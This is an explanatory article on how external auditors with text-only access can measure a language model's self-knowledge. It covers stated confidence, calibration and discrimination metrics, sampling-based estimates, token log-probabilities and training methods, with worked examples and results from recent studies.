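# What outside auditors can learn about a model's self-knowledge through text alone

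## What is a model's self-knowledge, and what can an auditor see?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or part of a word at a time. People often ask a model about itself, and it may answer that it is 90% sure of a date, that it cannot solve a certain kind of puzzle, or that it never flatters anyone. Such statements are called self-reports, and a model's self-knowledge is the degree to which its self-reports are true. A model that accurately estimates how likely its answers are to be correct has some self-knowledge, whether or not it is conscious.

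An outside auditor examines a model without working for the company that built it. Most auditors use the model as its customers do, through an API that takes in prompts and returns replies, and they see only text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this level of access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

Asking a model about itself is appealing largely because it is easy. Behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a released model will meet, and long tasks with tools and several parties are expensive to stage. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that developers may therefore turn to the model's own account of what it would do. But a fluent account is weak evidence of self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that models learn from text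 full of people describing their own minds, so they can imitate introspection without doing any. An auditor needs to check the model's words against other evidence, and which evidence depends on the kind of self-report.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Confidence in an answer is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to check. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer to a question and then estimate the probability that it was correct. They noted that this estimate is really about the world, since the truth of the answer does not depend on which model proposed it. An auditor with an answer key, or with a program that runs submitted code, can therefore mark the answer and check the estimate from text alone. Essays and open-ended advice are harder to check because, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion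 in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), researchers have yet to settle what counts as correct or whose probability to measure.

A model's knowledge of its limits is its knowledge of what it can and cannot do, and it is most useful before the model attempts a task. This knowledge can be checked against task results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model for its probability of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had it do the tasks in a separate run. They had to set the reasoning budget of reasoning models to zero, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. *Blind Spots* (2026),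 a more recent comparison on command-line tasks, also found that models overestimated their success, but by very different amounts. On one benchmark, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

A model's ability to predict its own successes may not be knowledge of itself. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, and acknowledged that a model might be learning how hard the question is for anybody. To test this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The predictions therefore reflected something specific to the model, but the effect was small, and an auditor who tests only one model would not see it.

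The same problem is more serious for the next kind, description of one's own behaviour. An auditor can check these descriptions by asking the model how often it would do something, then putting it in that situation many times and counting. Blandfort and Pawar did this across nine evaluations and twelve model configurations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer in each subject when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B estimated its own rate at 0% for every subject. Over the nine evaluations, the correlation between self-report and measured behaviour was +0.04, close to zero. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28. Any accuracy in the self-reports therefore seems to have come from knowledge of AI assistants as a class.

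Other experiments give more favorable evidence of self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models further on examples of insecure code. The models could then state "The code I write is insecure", even though they had not been trained to describe the habit. An auditor can test that claim by requesting some code and inspecting it.

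Reports of internal states are especially hard to check, because there is no known correct answer to whether a model is "interested" in a conversation, and its outward behaviour doesn't settle the question. Lindsey argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, and sets out conditions that an introspective report must meet. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must also not have inferred the state by rereading its own earlier output. When a model describes itself as a transformer-based language model, the report is accurate but may well fail the dependence condition, since the model could have learned the phrase in training and repeated it without introspecting.

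Investigators can therefore check a model's self-report against an internal state that they have altered or measured. To alter one, Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference back in during an unrelated conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. With the best settings, the model succeeded about 20% of the time.

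Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate states such as how happy or focused they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes, which are simple readouts trained on activations. Where ratings and probes were reliably related, the probe reading taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the reading taken after it explained 13.6%. The question itself had changed the state, and a question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much.

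*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sensibly scores several kinds of self-knowledge separately, but its "self-image" score is easy to mistake for one of these checks. The test asks a model the same personal question ten times, such as its favourite ice cream flavour, and adds up the squared share of each answer. Ten vanillas score 1; five vanillas and five chocolates score 0.5. The score measures only how consistent the answers are. There is no fact about a language model's favourite ice cream for them to match, and even on questions that do have a true answer, a model can give the same false one every time.

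### From a question to a reply

Which checks an auditor can run depends on which parts of the machinery are visible. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those lists pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model adds an update to the running list at each position, partly by drawing in information from earlier positions. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

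$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. These intermediate numbers are the activations. They belong to this prompt, and another prompt produces others. The numbers that determine the updates are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every question anyone asks.

After the last layer the model converts the final activations into one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. That score is a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

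$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of three words, that "Canberra" gets a logit of 4.0, "Sydney" 2.6 and "Melbourne" 0.5. The probabilities are then about 78%, 19% and 2%. Many interfaces that reveal these probabilities give them as logarithms, called log-probabilities, and the one for "Canberra" is about −0.24. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, it takes the most likely token instead. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

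If the model samples "Canberra" and the auditor asks how sure it is, the model might write "95%". It produces that figure the same way it produced the answer, by computing logits through its layers and sampling a token. Nothing in this process ensures that the written 95% matches the 78% probability the model had assigned to "Canberra". The two signals agree in some cases and not in others, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want any study of confidence to state which one it tested.

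Many models write out a chain of thought, or intermediate working, before the answer, and the provider may or may not show this working to the auditor. The provider can also add hidden instructions before the user's prompt and filter the reply. A text-only auditor can only test the whole system at once and, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cannot study the filters separately from the model.

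Casper and colleagues borrow their names for the levels of access from software testing. With black-box access the auditor writes inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, commonly the token probabilities. White-box access opens everything, including the weights, and lets the auditor change the model as well as look at it. For the Australian question the division looks like this:

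| What exists | In the example | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | "Canberra", "95%" | yes | yes | yes |
| Logits or log-probabilities | 78%, 19%, 2% | no | usually | yes |
| Activations | the running lists at each layer | no | sometimes, in part | yes |
| Weights | the fixed numbers behind every update | no | no | yes |

Casper and colleagues add an intermediate level of access, "de facto white-box", in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. Lindsey's injection experiment would be possible with this access, because it requires control of the model's activations but not a copy of the model.

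Outside-the-box access covers material about the model rather than the model itself: training data, documentation, source code, details of how the company deploys it, and results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues also list system logs, board minutes and interviews with staff as useful sources. An auditor might have plenty of this material and no special access to the model, or the reverse. The material can supply checks that prompting would not. For example, a hidden instruction to sound confident would explain the "95%", and an auditor could compare the model's denials that it gives in to pushback with the company's own record of how often it does.

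Papers define these access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a view of the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also put one form of fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's own data) under grey-box, while Casper and colleagues allow it only from de facto white-box upwards. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, system prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the model's internals. Two auditors could both truthfully report grey-box access without having received any of the same things. A list of what the auditor received is therefore more informative than the label.

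### Calibration and discrimination

Once an auditor has a set of answers, each with a confidence level and marked right or wrong, they can check the confidence for calibration and discrimination. A model can have either without the other. It is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. It discriminates if its confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, even if that confidence is too high or too low overall.

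The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ take the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

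Zero is perfect. For discrimination the usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name that helps nobody. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. Ties need a rule, and the standard one, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) sets out, gives them half credit:

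$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and $c^{-}$ is that of a randomly chosen wrong one. The half credit for ties matters a lot for stated confidence, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 90% confidence for every answer. All ten answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Its six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, all tied in confidence. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5.

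Model B gives 80% confidence to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. Accuracy equals confidence in both bins, so the ECE is 0. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 24 pairs. The four right answers at 80% win against the three wrong answers at 40%, for 12 wins, and tie with the one wrong answer at 80%, for 4 ties. The two right answers at 40% tie with the three wrong answers at 40%, for 6 more ties, and lose to the wrong answer at 80%, for 2 losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives 17 out of 24, or about 0.71.

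Model A's calibration can be repaired by changing every "90%" in its replies to "60%", which lowers its ECE to 0. Its AUROC stays at 0.5 because the answers are all still tied, so a user still can't tell which four to distrust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that, for any model, predicting the overall accuracy every time is enough to push ECE towards zero. ECE can also get worse while AUROC stays the same. Changing Model B's 80% to 100% and its 40% to 80% raises its ECE to 0.30, as bad as Model A's was, but doesn't change its AUROC because the order of the answers is the same.

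| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A as it stands (90%) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Model A relabelled (60%) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Model B as it stands (80% and 40%) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Model B relabelled (100% and 80%) | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both properties, so it is useful for breaking ties but poor for diagnosis. For example, an auditor could not tell from the score alone why Model B relabelled does worse than Model A relabelled.

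Researchers disagree about which measure deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is less useful for deployment because it does not show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because the confidence numbers models write are often on the wrong scale but may still be in the right order. For judging self-knowledge, discrimination seems more informative than calibration. An outsider with an answer key can correct calibration without changing the model, as the crossing-out shows, but relabelling Model A's single number cannot reveal which of its answers are more likely to be right. Calibration matters more to a user with no answer key, who has to take the 90% at face value.

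ECE depends on how answers are binned. Li and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers in each. Using too few bins can hide severe miscalibration. Suppose Model C assigns 80% confidence to five answers, two of them right, and 40% to another five, four of them right. With all ten answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each confidence level, it is 0.40. The AUROC of 7/24 also reveals the problem, because Model C tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

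Ten answers are also far too few in practice. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets exactly four out of five right about a quarter of the time, so Model B's 80% could easily be luck.

Developers could publish these figures, but they mostly do not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. To find out whether a model is right about 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, an outsider will usually have to ask it questions, record its stated confidence and grade its answers.

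## Can text alone show whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated?

An auditor who can grade a model's answers can measure its calibration from text alone. But the confidence a model states depends partly on how the auditor asks for it, and researchers have tried at least half a dozen ways of asking.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told models to "provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct". In a variant, the model gives several guesses with a probability for each, and the auditor keeps the one the model rated most likely. The variant draws on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident once they have considered other answers.

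An auditor can also get the answer first and ask for the probability in a second turn. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked the second question in a fresh chat, because people often spot other people's errors more easily than their own. The fresh chat may matter, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which chat models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

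With a verbal scale, the model picks a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the auditor converts the phrase into a number. Tian and colleagues based the numbers either on a survey of what 123 people took each phrase to mean or on the model's accuracy on practice questions. In the second method, if the answers a model called "Likely" were right 60% of the time, "Likely" became 60%. This method gives much better calibration on the harder question sets, but the improvement comes from the auditor's conversion rather than from the model.

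Here are their ECE figures for GPT-4, where lower is better. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| How GPT-4's confidence was obtained | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
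| Verbal scale, numbers from the survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Verbal scale, numbers from practice questions | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |

The one-guess prompt has the lowest error in the table on TriviaQA, but its error on TruthfulQA is more than fourteen times as high. An auditor who tested the model only on TriviaQA would have reported that it was well calibrated.

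The best-known finding of Tian and colleagues is that stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. They could not see those probabilities for closed models, so they estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting the answers (the last row of the table). For closed models, they were therefore comparing two text-only methods.

### Agreement between samples

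Sample agreement does without a stated number. The auditor takes the model's answer $y$, asks the same question $M$ more times, and computes the share of new answers $\hat{y}_i$ that match:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y]$$

If the first answer is "Canberra" and seven of ten further answers agree, the confidence is 70%.

The auditor has to decide what counts as a match, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The method sorts the sampled answers into groups by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread:

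$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

With text alone, $p_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$. The entropy is 0 when every sample means the same thing and rises as the samples vary more in meaning. Suppose ten replies consist of four "Canberra", three "It's Canberra" and three "Sydney". Grouping them by meaning gives a 7–3 split and an entropy of 0.61. Grouping them by wording gives 4–3–3 and 1.09, which makes the model look much less certain than it is.

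Sample agreement did very well in some early tests. Xiong and colleagues compared it with stated confidence for GPT-3.5. On school arithmetic problems, AUROC was 0.548 for stated confidence and 0.927 for agreement among five samples. The gain was smaller on professional law questions, from 0.522 to 0.656, and the two measures scored about the same on a set of common-sense questions.

With newer models and trivia questions, the order reversed, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement between samples did. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further samples. Agreement scored lower partly because three samples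 allow only four possible scores, which produces many ties. Repeated errors were a larger problem. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further samples gave the same wrong answer. Arithmetic slips probably vary from sample to sample, but a model repeats a wrong fact it absorbed in training.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the "self-consistency" of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, over ten samples. The self-consistency score counts how many of the ten samples were correct, so computing it requires an answer key. The result is therefore not evidence that agreement between samples alone can identify wrong answers.

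### What has changed since 2023

The models of 2023 were poor at stating their confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidences fell mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. GPT-4, the best of their five models, had an average AUROC of 0.627. On the arithmetic problems, with step-by-step reasoning, it stated 100% confidence in every answer. Because it got 93.6% of them right, its ECE was a misleadingly low 0.064, even though its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

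The best recent models do better. For the benchmark *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and computed Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was also one of the newest. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question, so an auditor can't assume that miscalibrated models are always overconfident.

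Some later flagship models also fail to vary their confidence sensibly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers to research questions at 90–100%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 separated its answers more. Across the models tested, accuracy fell far short of the stated 90–100%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, models from several families also gave wrong answers with high confidence. When these models wrote that they did not know, their stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little to what they had already written.

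Small models are the extreme case of overconfidence. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia answers but got only 57% of them right. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three other small models on mathematics problems. All three stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and the confidence they stated for wrong answers also clustered at high values. For models like these, "95%" is closer to a habit of phrasing than to an estimate, which an auditor can discover with a few dozen questions.

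### A warning and a debate

Better prompts can improve a model's stated confidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested two additions to the prompt on 18 models used as judges of text, mostly from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. In one task, a model read a summary of a news article, answered True or False to whether it captured the important content, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The basic prompt already defined 95 or more as absolute certainty and about 50 as meaning that either answer was defensible.

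The first addition was a warning that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and told the model to look for reasons it might be wrong. The second was a debate in which the model had to argue for True, then for False, before deciding.

To separate the effects of the warning and the debate, Hsiao added them one at a time on ten of the models, using 2,700 claims that the models had to check against a source document. The warning alone lowered calibration error on all ten, by between 1.1 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 7.1 points (GPT-4.1). Adding the debate did not improve calibration further on average. It raised the error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by about two points, though not back to where it had started. The debate did spread the confidences over more of the scale on six of the ten models.

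The two additions together had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% in Hsiao's calibration plot, and from 9.1% to 3.3% in the model-by-model results. The warning alone reduced it to 4.2%. With the longer prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points for the five older models but rose by an average of 0.7 points for the five newer ones.

It is less clear that the warning improved any model's self-knowledge. Hsiao told the models that they were overconfident, so they did not have to recognize it themselves. A model given this warning may simply lower its stated confidence, which helps if that confidence was too high. Hsiao did not measure AUROC, which a uniform lowering would leave unchanged. The Brier score improved in 67 of 90 combinations of model and task under the full prompt, but lower stated confidence could also produce that improvement.

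Hsiao mainly argues that stated confidence now rivals token probabilities for judging text, but it is uncertain how far the results carry over to factual questions. The judges had the source document in the prompt and were told to quote from it. A model answering from memory has nothing to reread, so arguing both sides may just draw on the same faulty memory twice. Hsiao excluded tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. On factual questions, the warning could even do harm by pushing an underconfident model's stated confidence further from its true accuracy. The closest Tian and colleagues came to testing a debate on factual questions was the several-guesses prompt, which helped a great deal on SciQ and hurt slightly on TriviaQA. An auditor can check whether the warning helps a given model by running the same factual questions with and without it, and should publish both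 results.

### The effect of difficulty

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on which questions it is asked. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied with difficulty. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and all but the smallest were underconfident on SciQ and on reading comprehension.

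Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which the task stays the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. American life tables supply the true probability, so nobody has to mark individual answers. As the margin widened from one year to twenty, the average stated probability rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, which was too small an increase because the true figure rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

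An auditor could find the same model overconfident or underconfident by picking harder or easier questions. Comparisons over time have the same weakness, because a fixed set of questions gets easier as models improve, and the gap between confidence and accuracy can close even if stated confidence doesn't change. Xiong and colleagues saw this when step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy. Overconfidence fell, but stated confidence was still between 80% and 100%.

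The life-expectancy task also shows that round numbers matter little unless a model gives nearly every answer one of the same two or three confidences. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a confidence by at most two and a half points. Models that reason before answering gave a multiple of 5% in 61% of cases, and ordinary chat models did so in 91%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.040. Claude Haiku 3 always rounded, but its main problem was that it stated 80% on average when the true figure was 53%.

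### Wording, marking and counting

Small changes in how a model is asked for its confidence can change the number it gives, even when its answers stay fixed. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's original answers and reworded the confidence question, for example by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong instead of right. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold, which would matter to a company that sends anything below 80% to a human. Calibration also varied with when the question was asked. DeepSeek's expected calibration error was 0.029 when it gave its confidence with the answer and 0.133 when it was asked about the same answer in a second call. A calibration score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

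Errors in the answer key can also distort measured calibration. A right answer marked wrong looks like an overconfident mistake, and such cases may make up a larger share of a better model's apparent mistakes. The official TriviaQA answers credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the correct answer, eight, counted as an error. After Meyer and colleagues rechecked every answer marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. They did not recheck the answers marked right, so any wrong answers that the key accepted still counted as correct.

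Using another model to mark answers, as Tian and colleagues did, is convenient, but the marking model needs the same scrutiny. In a trial on short biographies, Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 compare 100 of DeepSeek's claims with Wikipedia. Sonnet 5 marked 20 as contradicted, but checking by hand overturned 15 of those judgments.

Auditors need a separate rule for refusals. Michael and colleagues dropped replies they could not parse and 54 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". Some of these hedged replies may have been the models' most accurate statements of uncertainty. The researchers then kept only the questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of 230 logic puzzles.

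For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead scored a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. This stops a model from improving its score by skipping hard questions, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could still have roughly halved its score of 0.367 (lower is better) by refusing everything, because each refusal scores 0.1875 on average. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. The rule treats them as admissions of ignorance, which they were not. An auditor should report refusals separately and show how the score changes under another rule.

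Auditors also need many questions. To show that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, to within three points either way, an auditor needs about 385 answers at that confidence level. Measuring discrimination precisely requires many errors, and good models make few. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers determines a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.11. The difference between its 0.956 and Sonnet's 0.937 is therefore too small to show which model discriminates better. Harder questions would produce more errors, but they would also change the result, for the reasons Michael and colleagues found. It is safer to ask more questions of the kind the model will be asked in use.

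### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to give better numbers. One method, which Wang and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, gives each response a reward that depends on both correctness and confidence:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%. The model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right.

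Training can reward only the confidence numbers the model writes, and a model like this rarely writes low ones. Wang and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage of training on examples that cover the whole scale. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question over 50 attempts and the mark for that answer. For example, if the model's success rate on a question is 40%, a right answer, marked 100%, gets a target of 70%.

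They trained on mathematics and tested on both mathematics and other subjects:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| Examples only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
| Examples, then reward | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

Even the best version had twice the expected calibration error (ECE) outside mathematics. The examples-only row is more worrying. On unfamiliar subjects, that training nearly halved the ECE, which an auditor who measured nothing else would have recorded as a clear improvement, but it also made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

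Another training method also left a model less well calibrated on new kinds of question than on familiar ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B to state the confidence that a probe read from its activations. Expected calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on new ones. Both improvements are large, but the remaining error was nearly five times as high on the new questions.

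Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, using how often it had answered each question correctly in ten attempts as the target. The first training run used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so almost every example had a high confidence target, and the model learned nothing useful. A second run, which Cacioli presents as exploratory, included the questions it got wrong. AUROC then rose from 0.554 to 0.774 on new trivia questions, but only from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam not used in training. After the second run, the model almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.

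Training carries over only partly to new questions, so a good score on a well-known benchmark may overstate how well calibrated a model is on the questions its users ask. Fresh questions avoid this problem, which is one reason to write a private set, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did. But outsiders can't check a private answer key, and Meyer and colleagues could find TriviaQA's mistakes only because it is public.

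## What do token probabilities add, and can repeated sampling replace them?

A model can write that it is 95% sure of "Canberra" after assigning the word a probability of 78%. An auditor who has an answer key and can see token probabilities can check whether they predict correct answers better than the model's stated confidence does. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate those probabilities, most simply by asking each question many times.

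### Which models return token probabilities

Interfaces that offer log-probabilities usually return them for the few most likely tokens at each position, not for the whole vocabulary. Hsiao lists how many the main closed models return:

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | none |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | none |
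| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025, March 2026 | at most 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | none |
| Claude, all models | | none |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 probably return log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, which always reason before answering, do not return them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the "none" setting for reasoning to GPT-5.1. Its entries for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) do not mention log-probabilities. For models newer than those in the table, an auditor should request them to find out whether the model returns them.

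For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested which endpoints return log-probabilities by sending the single letter "x" to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23%) returned them, including xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many models with public weights. The number of log-probabilities returned also depended on the provider. Hsiao's table lists 20 for GPT-4o, but Microsoft's Azure service returned only five.

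Providers have a reason to hold these numbers back, which is that they leak facts about the model. The last step of the computation multiplies the final activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits:

$$z = W h$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $h$ has 4,000 numbers. Each list of logits then has 100,000 entries, but the lists can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. Someone who collects enough lists can count these directions to learn the model's width, which its developer may regard as a trade secret. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to extract both the width and the final matrix of proprietary models, and other research that reconstructed a prompt from the model's output. A provider that puts hidden instructions in its prompts may not want to make them easier to reconstruct.

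### Turning token probabilities into a confidence score

An answer often takes several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities penalizes long answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore define token confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If an answer has five tokens with a probability of 90% each, the product is 59% but the geometric mean is 90%.

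Like a count of samples sorted by wording, this score understates the model's confidence when its probability is split between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

In Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 method, the model receives a question together with its own proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is the confidence score. This avoids the problem of multiple wordings, because all the ways of wording the answer lead to the same one-word judgment. The probability can also separate a 55% "true" from a 99% one, which look identical in text.

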